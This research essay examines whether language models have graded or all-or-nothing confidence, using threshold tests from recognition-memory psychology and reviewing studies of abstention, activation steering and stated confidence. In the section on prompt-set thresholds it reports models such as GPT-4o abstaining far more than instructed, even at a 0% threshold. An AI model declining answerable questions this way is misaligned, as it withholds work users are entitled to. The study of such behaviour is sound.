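A probe can show that a model's activations differ between a claim it barely accepts and one it firmly accepts. Measuring plateaus along a confidence direction could show whether later layers respond to that difference. Researchers could start with prompts that give a claim increasingly strong support, from a rumour to a school register, and save the activations at an early layer. They could then move from each activation to the next in small steps, to stay close to activations the model actually produces, and record the effect on a late layer.

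If only graded confidence matters, the late layer should keep changing along the whole path. If the model turns confidence into a verdict, the parts of the computation that depend on the verdict should stay flat, jump, and then stay flat again. One simple measure is the share of the total change that falls in the steepest fifth of the path. This share would be 20% if the change were steady and close to 100% if it were sudden. Researchers would have to calculate it separately for each claim, since averaging across claims could hide the jumps.

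The measurement should use scores from before the softmax, or late activations, instead of probabilities. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, and the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" rises steadily from 4 to 8, the probability of "yes" rises only from 0.982 to 0.9997. The probability would seem to plateau even though the model's internal response was graded.

Running the same test on a language direction, with the same number of layers in between, would show whether the method can detect a jump where Finlayson and colleagues found basins. It would also help to run the model on the real intermediate prompts without altering its activations. If those activations stay spread out through the late layers, but artificial points between them move toward one end or the other, the jump probably results from pushing the activations off their usual path. If the real activations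 also gather into two groups, the case for a threshold is much stronger. Researchers would still need to vary the task, because the groups might correspond to answering "yes" or "no" rather than to accepting or rejecting the claim.

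## Can the methods psychologists use to detect thresholds be applied to models?

For more than sixty years, psychologists have tried to detect thresholds from people's answers alone, because they can't swap one of a person's memories for another and see what changes. Most of this work is about recognition memory. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words and then see those words mixed with new ones. They say whether each word is old (on the list) or new, and often how sure they are. Psychologists disagree about whether these answers draw on a graded sense of familiarity or only on a few all-or-nothing states. Researchers could run the same tests on a language model by replacing old and new words with true and false claims.

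### States or strengths

The usual discrete account is the two-high-threshold model. A person detects an old word as old with probability *d* and a new word as new with probability *e*. Otherwise they are uncertain and guess "old" with probability *g*. The thresholds are called "high" because, in this model, people never detect an old word as new or a new word as old. In a language model, the three states would be accepted, rejected and undecided.

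Gutkin, Suero and colleagues (2024), in *Benefits of multinomial processing tree models with discrete and continuous variables*, note that memory strength may still be continuous in the discrete model, as long as the person answering cannot distinguish between strengths within a state. The discrete model is therefore compatible with both the categorical-only and the graded-then-thresholded hypotheses. Tests of it can show whether graded information reaches the answer, but not whether any existed before that point.

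Signal detection theory is the main rival. It assumes that every word has some degree of familiarity, and that old words are more familiar on average than new ones, though the two ranges overlap. People say "old" when familiarity exceeds a cut-off, which they can move to suit the task. This is close to the graded-only hypothesis.

### A line and a curve

The two accounts predict different ROCs. An ROC plots the hit rate *H* (the share of old words that people call old) against the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of new words that they call old) as people become more willing to say "old". In the threshold model, only *g* changes:

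H = d + (1 − d)g

F = (1 − e)g

Solving the second equation for *g* and substituting it into the first gives

H = d + F(1 − d)/(1 − e),

which is a straight line.

For signal detection, suppose that familiarity is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for new words, and mean μ and standard deviation *v* for old ones. With a cut-off at *t*,

H = Φ((μ − t)/v) and F = Φ(−t),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. These points form a curve. If z is the inverse of Φ, then z(F) = −t, and so

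z(H) = μ/v + z(F)/v.

The curve becomes a straight line with slope 1/*v* in these z-coordinates. A slope below 1 means that familiarity varies more among old words than among new ones.

The threshold model's line bends in z-coordinates, but the bend is easy to miss. The table compares the threshold model (*d* = *e* = 0.6) with a signal detection curve (μ = 1.68, *v* = 1) that passes through the same middle point.

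| g | F | H, threshold | H, signal detection | z(F) | z(H), threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.66 | −1.28 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.52 | 1.28 |

A straight line fitted to the last two columns has an R² of 0.97, although the points come from a pure threshold model. The bend is clear only from the slopes between neighbouring points, which rise from 0.72 to 1.39.

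The accounts' predictions differ much more when people are very reluctant to say "old". At a false-alarm rate of 0.01, signal detection predicts a hit rate of 0.26, while the threshold model still predicts 0.61 because people don't need to guess about words they detect.

### Why curved ROCs didn't settle the dispute

Human ROCs are almost always curved, as McAdoo, Key and Gronlund report in *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*, and this long seemed to favour signal detection. But most of these ROCs came from confidence ratings. Researchers treated each rating as a separate cut-off, counting the words with the highest rating, then those with the highest two, and so on. The threshold model predicts a straight line for such data only if people are always highly confident about words they detect. McAdoo and Gronlund (2016) explain in *Relative judgment theory and the mediation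 of facial recognition* that Province and Rouder dropped this "certainty assumption" in 2012 and showed that a discrete model could then produce a curve too.

Researchers can also skip the ratings and change how willing people are to say "old", for example by changing the proportion of old words in the test, but this hasn't settled the matter either. According to McAdoo, Key and Gronlund, Bröder and Schütz found in 2009 that the threshold model fit such data better, Dubé and colleagues found the opposite in 2012, and a 2013 analysis that allowed for each model's flexibility favoured the threshold model again.

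### Straight lines in language models

Two studies by Jon-Paul Cacioli apply signal detection theory to language models, with right answers in place of old words and wrong answers in place of new ones. In the first, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, or 168,000 trials in all. Cacioli used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the counterpart of familiarity. The slopes in z-coordinates were between 0.52 and 0.84, compared with about 0.80 for human recognition memory.

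The second study, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), added Gemma 2 9B, bringing the total to 224,000 trials. On trivia questions at a temperature of 1, the slopes ranged from 0.78 to 1.18. Straight lines fitted the points with R² values of at least 0.988.

The slopes are less certain than these fits suggest. Llama-3-8B-Base had a slope of 0.78 in the first study and 1.18 in the second, which reused the same trials. The second study also corrected a scoring program that had rejected right answers because they were inside longer sentences. The program had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. But the correction barely changed Llama's slope, so the most likely cause of the difference is that the two studies sorted the log-probabilities into different bins. Even after the correction, Cacioli found that 18.4% of a sample of the answers the program still rejected were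 right. Counting right answers as wrong can distort an ROC's shape.

Cacioli takes the good fits as support for normally distributed evidence, and uses signal detection theory to measure performance rather than to explain how models work. The fits do count against the strictest threshold model. With *d* = *e* = 0.6 and seven evenly spaced guessing rates, one for each point in the second study, that model gives an R² of only about 0.89.

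They don't rule out discrete states in general, though, as a variation on the earlier two-state example shows. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones and rejects the rest. Within each state, log-probability is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 (in arbitrary units), and its average is 1.5 higher for accepted answers. If seven cut-offs divide the answers into eight equal groups, a straight line fitted in z-coordinates has an R² of 0.995, and the AUROC is 0.78. Both numbers are within the ranges Cacioli found on the trivia questions, even though this model has only two states.

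The example drops the certainty assumption. That assumption would be hard to defend for log-probabilities, which are continuous by construction and depend both on how common an answer's words are and on whether the model accepts the answer. In the first study, Cacioli had models score right answers taken from a reference list. In most conditions, the models gave these answers no higher probability than their own wrong answers, but much higher probability than wrong answers chosen at random.

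A better ROC would use plain yes-or-no answers and vary how willing the model is to say yes. Temperature is unsuitable for this because it also changes which answers the model gives. A prompt might work, but in Cacioli's first study, asking for caution made two models refuse about a tenth of the questions and become worse at separating right from wrong answers. Newer models respond better to such prompts. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, warned GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium that one of two possible answers carried a high risk, and all three shifted their cut-offs in the appropriate direction. Researchers could trace an ROC with a range of such warnings, including some strict enough to push false alarms down to about 1%, where the line and the curve are far apart.

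### Confidence after a miss

A sharper test looks at the confidence ratings people give when they miss an old word. Suppose people study some words once and others three times. In the threshold model, extra study makes a word easier to detect, but has no effect on their ratings if they still fail to detect it. Let D be the probability of detecting a word at a given strength, and let δ(r) and γ(r) be the probabilities of giving rating *r* to detected and undetected words. Then

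P(r) = Dδ(r) + (1 − D)γ(r),

and only D depends on strength. Someone who calls an old word new must have been guessing, so they should be equally sure of this for weak and strong words. Province and Rouder call this conditional independence.

Signal detection theory predicts that people will be less sure when they miss a strong word than when they miss a weak one. Suppose familiarity has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0.5 for weak words and 1.5 for strong ones. If people say "new" when familiarity is below 0.75, and are fairly sure of that answer when it is below 0, they will be fairly sure about 52% of the weak words they miss but only 29% of the strong ones.

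Province and Rouder's results favoured discrete states, as did Kellen and Klauer's 2015 analysis of nine experiments, though Chen, Starns and Rotello reported a possible violation of conditional independence. McAdoo and colleagues found that the outcome may depend on which new words are used. When the new words were closely related to the old ones (such as "bow" for "arrow"), students were fairly sure about 67% of the weak words they missed and 61% of the strong ones. With unrelated new words, the figures were 68% and 67%. McAdoo and colleagues suggest that people use graded information when the task requires it. But the two experiments' results are not very far apart, and individuals varied a lot in both.

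To run this test on a language model, researchers could train it on invented facts about where botanists went to school, with some facts in a few documents and others in many. They would then ask it to rate each claim from 1 (certainly false) to 6 (certainly true). Among the true claims rated below 4, they would compare the ratings of the rare and frequent ones. A single rating would be better than a verdict followed by a confidence rating, because a model that has just written "false" may base its confidence on that word. Researchers should also train several copies, randomly assigning the facts to the two groups each time. Otherwise the frequent facts that a model misses might be those with the most confusing names.

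Models often use rating scales too coarsely for this test. On one task, Mistral-Medium used essentially two points of Servajean and Servajean's five-point scale. According to Cacioli, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that more than 78% of ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers. A model that gives every missed claim the same rating would pass the test for discrete states even if it had finely graded confidence.

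Another difficulty is that language models sometimes firmly reject true claims, which the high-threshold model rules out. The true claims a language model misses would then be a mixture of firm rejections and guesses. More training documents could change the proportions, so the ratings of missed claims would vary with the number of documents even if every state were all-or-nothing.

Researchers can allow for this by looking at all the ratings, not just those for missed claims. If a model has only two states, its ratings at every strength must be a mixture of the same two distributions. For example, if 10% of ratings are middling for both the weakest and the strongest claims, 10% should be middling at every strength in between. A graded state that moved up the scale as strength increased would usually produce more middling ratings in between, but so could a third, undecided state. To tell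 three states from a continuum, researchers would need at least four strengths and four different ratings.

### Second choices after an error

If people have graded information, they should still have some of it when their first answer is wrong. Swets, Tanner and Birdsall proposed a test of this in 1961, which Kellen and Klauer (2011) discuss in *Evaluating models of recognition memory using first- and second-choice responses*. People see four options, one of them correct, and make a first and a second choice. In the simplest threshold model, where people can detect only the correct option, a wrong first choice means they were guessing. Their second choice is then a guess among the other three options and will be right one time in three.

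Signal detection theory predicts better second choices than a threshold model does, because the correct option is often a close second when it isn't first. Suppose there are four options, and the correct one's average familiarity is one standard deviation higher than that of the others. Signal detection theory then predicts that people get 55% of first choices right, and also 55% of second choices after an error. A threshold model in which people detect the correct option 40% of the time and otherwise guess also predicts 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% for first choices, but only 33% for second choices, because those are guesses among the three remaining options.

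Second choices can also beat one in three if people rule out a wrong option. Someone who does this and guesses wrongly among the other three has two options left, and will be right half the time. A later version of the test avoids this problem by comparing words people studied less (weak) with words they studied more (strong). Studying the correct word more doesn't help people rule out the others, so the threshold model predicts equally good second choices for both. Kellen and Klauer ran this version in 2014 with three options, and people's second choices were right 55% of the time for weak words and 63% for strong ones. McAdoo and Gronlund found similar differences for faces, 55% against 62% with the same photographs at study and test, and 57% against 61% with different photographs of the same people.

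These results favour graded information, but Kellen, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016) found that a discrete model, Duncan Luce's low-threshold model from 1963, could explain the 2014 results about as well. In Luce's model, new words can cross the threshold too. Suppose a language model accepts each wrong option with probability 0.2, and the correct one with probability 0.5 if the evidence is weak or 0.8 if it is strong. It ranks the options it accepts above those it rejects, and otherwise ranks them at random. After an error, its second choice will be right about 43% of the time with weak evidence and 60% with strong evidence, even though it can only accept or reject each option.

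Models accept many falsehoods, so good second choices would be weak evidence of graded confidence. Second choices that stayed at chance for every strength of evidence would be more informative, because a model that used graded information to rank the options would probably do better than guessing.

This test is easy to run on a model, because researchers can take the second choice directly from the scores of the four answer letters. Unlike with the ROC, it doesn't matter that these scores are continuous, because if their variation had nothing to do with the truth, second choices would still be correct only as often as chance. The first choice has to be the highest-scoring letter, because drawing it at random would produce some "errors" where the model had scored the correct answer highest. Researchers should also shuffle the options, in case the model is biased towards certain letters.

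Asking the model to try again is riskier, because it may treat the request as evidence that it was wrong. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) compared models' accuracy after a rebuttal with chance. On a five-option question, the weaker models mostly rose only to chance level, while the stronger ones did about the same as before or worse. These answers may reflect the rebuttal as much as any information left over from the first attempt.

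The questions also have to be hard enough that the model makes enough errors to analyze. In Cacioli's first study, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 97.5% of 2,000 four-option questions right, which leaves only 50 errors. If its second choices on those 50 questions were guesses, the share that were right could easily fall anywhere between 20% and 47%.

The speed of an error can also carry information. Voormann, Rothe-Wulf and colleagues (2021), in *Does speed of recognition predict two-alternative forced-choice performance?*, tested this in an experiment planned jointly by researchers who had made opposite predictions. After misjudging a word quickly, people did worse at choosing between that word and another than after misjudging it slowly. This counts against the view that undetected words leave no information, but a discrete model in which people sometimes detect new words as old predicts the same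 result. A transformer has no direct equivalent of speed, because it uses the same number of layers for every token.

In studies of people, ranking tasks have tended to support graded information, while confidence ratings have tended to support discrete states. Kellen and Klauer suggest that ranking encourages people to use graded information that they might otherwise ignore. A language model could likewise use graded confidence to rank four answers but not to judge a single claim, so a result from one task may not hold for the other.

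## Do models use graded confidence when deciding whether to answer?

A quiz contestant who can pass on a question should need more confidence to answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is larger. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether language models use confidence this way. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B factual questions under changing rules, and in one phase also steered Gemma's activations.

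### With and without the option to abstain

In the first phase, a model had to choose one of four answers to each of 1,000 questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% of them right. Kumaran and colleagues used the token probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. They used 1,000 other questions to rescale these probabilities so that they were closer to how often the model was right.

The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. Every question had a correct answer, but the prompt warned that some might not and advised that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

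They then modelled the chance of abstaining as

P(abstain) = σ(b₀ + b₁C + b₂D),

where *C* is the model's confidence from the first phase and *D* is how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the answers shuffled. Confidence from the first phase can't simply reflect a decision to abstain, because the model didn't yet have that option. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which this chance is one half, as with Smolin and Wilder's cut-offs:

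C* = −(b₀ + b₂D)/b₁.

Kumaran and colleagues put this threshold at about 0.77 for GPT-4o. The transition around it is very gradual. With their fullest set of predictors, *b*₁ is −5.26, so the chance of abstaining falls from 75% at a confidence of 0.56 to 25% at 0.98.

The threshold is less certain. With confidence as the only predictor, the coefficients were 2.746 and −4.871, which imply a threshold of 2.746/4.871, or about 56%. The 77% figure matches the fullest regression, which also includes features of each question's wording and topic. The other three models had thresholds of 38% (Gemma), 67.5% (Qwen) and 74% (DeepSeek) with the same prompt, so the prompt probably doesn't fully explain any model's threshold.

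Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on GPT-4o's abstentions as each of the other factors: the question's difficulty, its wording and how easy it was to find relevant text on Wikipedia. But confidence left most of the variation in abstentions unexplained. Using it alone to predict abstentions reduced the error (measured by log-loss) by only about 11%, compared with giving every question the same chance of abstention.

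### Steering Gemma's confidence

The third phase was a causal test. Kumaran and colleagues built a steering vector for Gemma as follows:

1. Take questions that Gemma answered correctly when it could have abstained.
2. Rank them by margin, which is the probability of Gemma's best answer minus the probability of abstaining.
3. Pick 25 questions from the 75 with the largest margins and 25 from the 75 with the smallest, so that each group has a similar mix of answer numbers.
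4. Average the activations at the last token of the prompt for each group, and subtract the low-margin average from the high-margin one.
5. Scale the result to 3% of the typical length of an activation, and add or subtract up to twice that amount while Gemma answers 500 other questions.

Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40.

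Steering could do this by changing Gemma's confidence or by changing how much confidence Gemma needs to answer. Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to separate these routes, multiplying the effect of steering on an intermediate variable by that variable's effect on the log-odds of abstaining. The effect through confidence was about 0.107 × −5.15 = −0.55, or 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. The effect through policy, meaning the curve that relates confidence to abstention, was −0.22, or 26.2%. A direct effect of −0.32 remained. The three effects add up to more than the total because the logistic model isn't linear, so the percentages aren't shares of a whole.

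A more serious problem is that the intermediate variable for "confidence" partly measures the decision it is supposed to explain. The variable is the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining (option 5). Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5 was more probable than every answer.

Suppose the four answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and abstaining, option "5", has 0.25. A vector that only makes the model less likely to print "5" might reduce that 0.25 to 0.10. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the probability of the most likely answer would rise from 0.40 to 0.48. The analysis would count this as a gain in confidence, even though the relative probabilities of the four answers hadn't changed.

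The steering vector may have the same problem, because the margin also includes the probability of abstaining. But Gemma answered all the questions in both groups, so the vector doesn't directly contrast answering with abstaining. The groups also differed more in average answer confidence (0.64 against 0.29) than in average probability of abstaining (0.12 against 0.27). So I think the vector probably partly represents confidence, but the experiment can't show how much of its effect comes from that. A vector built from the first phase, when Gemma couldn't abstain, would be a better test.

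### Thresholds set by the prompt

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a confidence threshold, *T*. Each model had to silently estimate how likely its answer was to be right, give the answer if the estimate was above *T*%, and otherwise choose option 5. *T* ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, with the same questions at each value.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. Kumaran and colleagues summarised each model's behaviour by the instructed threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Leaving out question difficulty, this is

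T* = shift + scale × C,

with *C* in percent. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. The last column of the table shows how far the threshold has to rise to take the chance of abstaining from 25% to 75%.

| Model | Scale | Shift | T* at 80% confidence | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46 | 68 points |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67 | 64 points |
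| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76 | 86 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54 | 36 points |

DeepSeek looks close to ideal here when difficulty is left out, which in effect treats every question as one of the hardest. For a question of average difficulty, its *T** at 80% confidence would be about 96.

GPT-4o was much too cautious when it was unsure. At a confidence of 54%, it was about as likely to abstain as to answer, even when the instructed threshold was 0%. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Dongsun Moon (2026) notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%.

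Confidence from the first phase helped predict which questions the models would skip. For GPT-4o, the threshold alone reduced prediction error by 10.5%, and adding confidence increased the reduction to 24.1%. For Gemma, adding confidence increased the reduction only from 34.2% to 36.8%.

Gemma had also barely responded to the threshold in the original prompt, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues therefore tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one with which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%. The result shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but choosing the prompt this way exaggerates how readily it does so. They didn't choose the paraphrase for how well confidence predicted abstention, so the choice is less likely to have exaggerated the smaller effect of confidence.

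### The argument from movable thresholds

The fourth phase suggests an argument against the categorical-only hypothesis. Suppose a model follows every instructed threshold but can only accept its best answer, reject it or be undecided. As the threshold rises, the model can stop answering the questions whose answers it rejects, then those it is undecided about, then those whose answers it accepts. The set of questions it answers can therefore shrink at most three times. If the set shrinks at each of the ten steps from 0% to 100%, and the model uses one internal quantity to decide whether to answer at every threshold, that quantity must have at least ten levels.

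The results fit this argument, but they don't establish its premise. One reason is that the questions are multiple choice, so a model could get several levels of confidence from all-or-nothing states. If it correctly rules out none, one, two or three of the wrong answers and guesses among the rest, its chance of being right is 25%, 33%, 50% or 100%. It could follow many thresholds fairly well by counting the remaining answers. Free-answer questions would make this much harder.

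Averages across questions are another difficulty. Suppose a model either accepts its best answer or doesn't. At a threshold of 50%, it abstains on 10% of the questions where it accepts the answer and 60% of the others. At a threshold of 90%, it abstains on 40% and 90%. A researcher sorts the questions by token probability into a high-confidence group, in which the model accepts 80% of its answers, and a low-confidence group, in which it accepts 20%. The abstention rates are then as follows:

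| Group | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 20% | 50% |
| Low confidence | 50% | 80% |

Raising the threshold quadruples the odds of abstaining in both groups, and moving from high to low confidence quadruples them at either threshold. A logistic model with one term for the threshold and one for confidence would fit these rates perfectly, even though the language model has only two states, so a good fit of this kind can't rule out the categorical-only hypothesis. A gradual curve averaged over questions can also hide a sharp switch on every question, just as average learning curves hide sudden learning in individuals.

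Kumaran and colleagues asked each question at all eleven thresholds, so researchers could find the threshold at which the model starts to abstain on each one. In the two-state example, this switching point is unrelated to confidence among the accepted answers. If the switching point rose with confidence even among the model's most confident answers, nearly all of which it should have accepted, two states wouldn't be enough to explain its behavior.

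The argument also assumes that the quantity stays the same while the cut-off moves. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence measured during the fourth phase already reflected the instructed threshold. This is partly arithmetic, because a higher probability of abstaining leaves less probability for the answers. But the instruction might also change how confident the model is.

Even a sound version of the argument would not rule out the graded-then-thresholded or dual hypotheses. A model could compare its graded confidence with whatever cut-off the prompt sets and still have its own threshold for treating a claim as true. The implicit threshold in the second phase may also not be a threshold for belief, because the model was prompted to be cautious and to give a "clearly correct" answer.

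### Do other models move their thresholds?

Moon found much weaker evidence that models use graded confidence when deciding whether to answer. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using short-answer questions instead of multiple choice. The prompt asked the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

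Moon also checked whether models abstained on a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, which a model with a fixed confidence in its answer should never do. Without the extra line, the models did this on an average of 13.5% of the questions, ranging from 1.4% to 40.1% depending on the version. Either their confidence changed with the instruction or they weren't consistently comparing it with the threshold.

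Yet graded information was available. Moon asked the models whether their own answers were correct, recalibrated the probability of "true" on labelled examples, and applied the threshold to that probability outside the models. With this method, the models would have answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, with accuracies of 71%, 82% and 89% respectively. When the models decided for themselves with the "I abstain" line, they answered 7% to 9% at all three thresholds.

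Part of the problem seems to be that the small models have trouble applying a threshold at all. When Moon told them how likely their answer was to be right, they still barely responded to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond when given the probability. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

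Training can improve this. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The model then answered 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. At each threshold it hadn't seen in training, the share it answered was between the shares at the neighbouring thresholds. This is consistent with the model moving a cut-off along a scale, although Moon trained only one such model. The scale might be the general difficulty of questions rather than the model's own confidence. An earlier version, trained on two thresholds, chose which questions to answer no better than a control trained with labels from a different model. The behaviour was also fragile, since adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made the four-threshold model answer 93% of the questions.

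Wang and colleagues found that their ten models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference, but applying the right cut-off to their stated confidence afterwards did help. For GPT-5-mini on very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, it raised the average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. A model that always abstained would have scored 0, so much of the gain may come from abstaining more often rather than from choosing well which questions to answer.

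These studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues stated a penalty, which the model had to convert into a threshold, while Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold and gave abstention its own number. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating both the penalty and the threshold, and uses the term "behavioral calibration" for adjusting correctly to any such threshold. Moon reports that when the same research group tested four frontier models with a similar rule, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would have scored better by always abstaining.

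Stronger models seem more likely to move their thresholds, but few do so accurately, and the wording matters a lot. I think this is moderate evidence against the categorical-only hypothesis for models such as GPT-4o, and very little evidence about the small models. A model that ignores the threshold it is given may still have graded confidence that it uses for something else.

Evidence that models use confidence to decide whether to answer also comes from a task with no stated threshold. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, had models either answer a question or delegate it to a teammate whose record they had seen. Nearly all the models delegated more to better teammates. For models that reveal token probabilities, Ackerman also measured how spread out the probabilities were when the model had answered the same questions earlier. In most cases, this spread predicted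 which multiple-choice questions the model would delegate, even after controlling for topic, length and apparent difficulty. The highest partial correlation for any model was nearly 0.5.

However, those surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough to beat both its own accuracy and its teammate's, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Ackerman also found that OpenAI's models nearly always delegated too little, which suggests that training affects a model's threshold for delegating.

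### Other reasons for declining to answer

A model can abstain for reasons other than low confidence. Kumaran and colleagues looked at Gemma's activations just before it answered in the first phase, when it could not yet abstain. These activations carried information about both token confidence and stated confidence. They also predicted which questions Gemma would later abstain on, with an AUROC of 0.77 after controlling for both confidence measures. The AUROC was still 0.75 after controlling for the probabilities of all four answers, or for difficulty and wording.

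Kumaran and colleagues don't know what this extra signal is. The information that a correctness probe added to the two confidence measures predicted abstention no better than chance (AUROC 0.51), so the signal doesn't seem to be better knowledge of whether the answer is right. It could be a graded kind of confidence that neither measure captures, or an all-or-nothing state, such as having found no acceptable answer on the list. The second prompt told the model to abstain in exactly that situation. If the signal is all-or-nothing, the result would fit the dual hypothesis better than the graded-only one.

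Other work has found triggers for declining to answer that look more all-or-nothing. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active for names the model doesn't recognise. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player, and removing its direction greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening a graded signal enough could also make the model refuse every time, so these results don't show that the feature is all-or-nothing.

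Whether a model answers or declines by default may depend on its training. Gemma 2 seems to decline by default, and recognising a name suresses this. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found the opposite in the models it studied, which attempted an answer unless something triggered a refusal. Only one of the features that made up the refusal direction accounted for the direction's causal effect, and it did so by producing the first word of a refusal. Steering along such a feature would change how often a model abstains, but not necessarily its confidence in any answer.

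Ambiguity can also keep a model from answering. According to *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier researchers found that a signal for ambiguity was concentrated in very few neurons, and that changing those neurons made a model ask for clarification instead of answering. A model might ask for clarification even when it is confident of the answer to each reading of the question.

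## Is a model's stated confidence an estimate of truth or a sign of commitment?

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's stated confidence is more a sign of whether the model will commit to its answer than an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Most users will read it as an estimate when a model gives 90% confidence in its answer about where the botanist went to school. If Kumaran is right, a model might have both a readiness to commit, which resembles a belief, and a graded estimate of the evidence, which resembles a credence, much as dualists think people have both beliefs and credences.

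### Rate first, decide later

Kumaran borrowed the design from experiments on rats. A rat smells a mixture of two odours, goes left or right according to the stronger one, and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. Its willingness to wait shows how confident it is in its choice. The version for language models has three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate request, it sees its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100.
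3. In another request, it sees its answer again and either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains, which sends "I don't know".

The request for a rating doesn't mention abstention. Kumaran also computed a log-probability confidence, which is the token probability of the chosen answer, rescaled using other questions.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B did this without writing out any reasoning, on factual questions (SimpleQA) and on harder science and mathematics questions (MMLU-Pro). Abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83%. Every model abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

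### The decision–truth gap

Kumaran compared how well each kind of confidence predicts the model's decision with how well it predicts the truth:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

If a measure scores committed answers above abstentions 80% of the time and right answers above wrong ones 55% of the time, its gap is 0.25.

| Questions | Model | Ten-step rating | 0–100 rating | Log-probability |
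|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The median gap was 0.13 for the ten-step rating, 0.02 for log-probability and 0.20 for the 0–100 rating. The last figure excludes Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where the model answered "100" more than 98% of the time. The pattern held when Kumaran removed a warning to be careful from the abstention prompt. Across four reasoning models and four sets of questions, the gap for the ten-step rating was positive in 15 of 16 cases, with a median of 0.16.

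Stated confidence can show a large gap without being an especially good guide to what a model will do. In six of the eight rows, the ten-step rating and log-probability predicted abstention about equally well, with AUROCs within 0.03. The rating usually had the larger gap because it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Confidence ratings sometimes predict correctness well, though. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had two models answer 100 trivia questions and state their confidence in each answer. The ratings predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the decision–truth gap for these ratings could be at most 0.044 and 0.063. These figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors, but they suggest that the size of the gap depends on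 the model and the questions.

### Why the gap can't settle it

A gap can arise even if stated confidence contains only noisy information about truth. Suppose a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below a cut-off. Stated confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however poorly it predicts truth. If stated confidence is normally distributed with the same standard deviation for right and wrong answers, and its mean is one standard deviation higher for right answers, its AUROC for correctness is 0.76. The gap is 0.24, about as large as the largest in the table.

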